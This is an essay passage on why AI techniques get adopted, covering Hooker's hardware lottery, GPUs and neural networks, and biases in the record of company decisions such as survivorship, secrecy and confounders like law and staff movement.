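Hooker (2020) gives fit a larger role in *The Hardware Lottery*. In Hooker's terms, an idea wins the hardware lottery when it beats its rivals because existing chips and software happen to suit it, whatever its merits.

The main example is the deep neural network, the kind of system behind today's language models. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but training requires multiplying large tables of numbers, and ordinary computer processors were bad at it. GPUs, which companies had developed for video games and animation, were good at it, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

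Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited systems built from logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Hooker argues that rule-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because of these languages.

This history is good evidence that poor fit can delay a valuable idea by decades. But payoff also mattered, since GPUs existed because people paid for games and films. Once neural networks had proved profitable, companies designed chips specially for them. Hooker notes that a new chip typically costs $30 to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer uses that already make money. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, partly because this creates a market for it.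 An idea may therefore fit today's chips well because of an earlier payoff.

It is harder to show that the lottery has made a better idea lose. Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, and they never became standard. Perhaps they would have succeeded on chips designed for them, or perhaps they weren't good enough. Hooker acknowledges that such questions are hard to answer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about language models, where hardware built for the transformer, the dominant design, may hold back text diffusion, which might prove better in the long run.

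Among alignment techniques, ready-made software may have given DPO the same kind of advantage over SLiC-HF.

### What the record leaves out

Rogers complains that researchers know too much about successes, because a failed innovation leaves little evidence to study. A technique that an AI company tried for two weeks and dropped may never appear in print. The published record will then understate the importance of fit if the technique failed because it was hard to add, or of payoff if it failed because users disliked it. Rogers suggests comparing a success with a failure from the same setting and following new ideas before anyone knows how they will turn out.

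Researchers at AI companies also tend to invent techniques that suit their own training, since they have to test them on it. Suppose they propose 80 techniques that are easy to fit into training and 20 that are hard, and companies adopt a fifth of each. Of the 20 adopted techniques, 16 will be easy. Someone who looked only at those 20 would think that ease greatly improves a technique's chances of adoption, although it made no difference. Comparing adoption rates, 16 of 80 against 4 of 20, avoids that mistake but misses any effect ease had on which techniques researchers invented, and therefore on which ones ended up in products.

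The secrecy of the largest companies also biases the evidence. The Allen Institute and Hugging Face are among the developers that describe their training most fully, and they have much less money and fewer staff than OpenAI or Google. Ease of fitting a technique into training probably matters more to them, so a history based mainly on their reports will overstate its importance across the industry. Reports from Meta and DeepSeek, which are larger and also publish a good deal, only partly correct this bias.

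When companies give reasons, the reasons may be partly public relations. Rogers found that some adopters are unable to say why they took up an innovation and others are unwilling to, especially if they did it for status. An AI company has an interest in presenting a commercial decision as a cautious one. That is a reason to treat OpenAI's 2024 statement about its text watermark with some caution, since the statement didn't mention the users OpenAI might lose. Meta's admission that it found complex reinforcement learning hard to run is easier to believe, because it doesn't make Meta look good.

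Independent records can help check people's recollections. In a study of how doctors took up a new drug, researchers checked the doctors' recollections against prescriptions held by drugstores. For AI developers, the nearest equivalents are dated code, internal documents and the accounts of former employees. These exist for only a few of the decisions that matter, and former employees may have their own reasons to slant their accounts.

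### Other causes to control for

At least four other causes can produce adoption that looks like the result of fit or payoff.

| Cause | How it can mislead | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A company obeys a rule, and its decision looks like a response to customers | The same company's products in places with and without the rule |
| Staff convictions | Employees push for a technique because they think it prevents harm, and its later profits look like the motive | Documents written before the decision |
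| Movement of staff | New employees already know the technique, so it looks easy for everyone | Similar companies that made no such hires |
| Published code | A free, working recipe spreads, and the method itself gets the credit | A similar method without published code, or adoption before and after the release |

Legal requirements are the easiest influence to isolate because they take effect on a known date and in a known jurisdiction. OpenAI's decision to make its watermark a default only in the European Union is therefore useful evidence. When staff move between developers, there are fewer independent cases to compare, as with the early use of RLHF at OpenAI and Anthropic. Public commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are harder to attribute to one motive because they can reflect both employees' convictions and concern for the company's reputation.

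Holding all four constant in every comparison would be a mistake. Published code and experienced staff reduce the work of adding a technique, so they are part of its fit when a developer decides whether to adopt it. If researchers compared only companies with the same code and skills, they would remove much of the effect they were trying to measure. Holding code and skills constant makes sense for the narrower question of whether a method's own simplicity helps it spread. Law raises a similar problem, because a fine for leaving out a safeguard changes the payoff of adding it. Reporting the fine separately from customer demand is clearer.

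Staff convictions may be the hardest to separate from the other factors, because people with strong views also choose what to work on. For example, OpenAI's early RLHF researchers made the method easier to fit into training well before the company had a product to sell with it.
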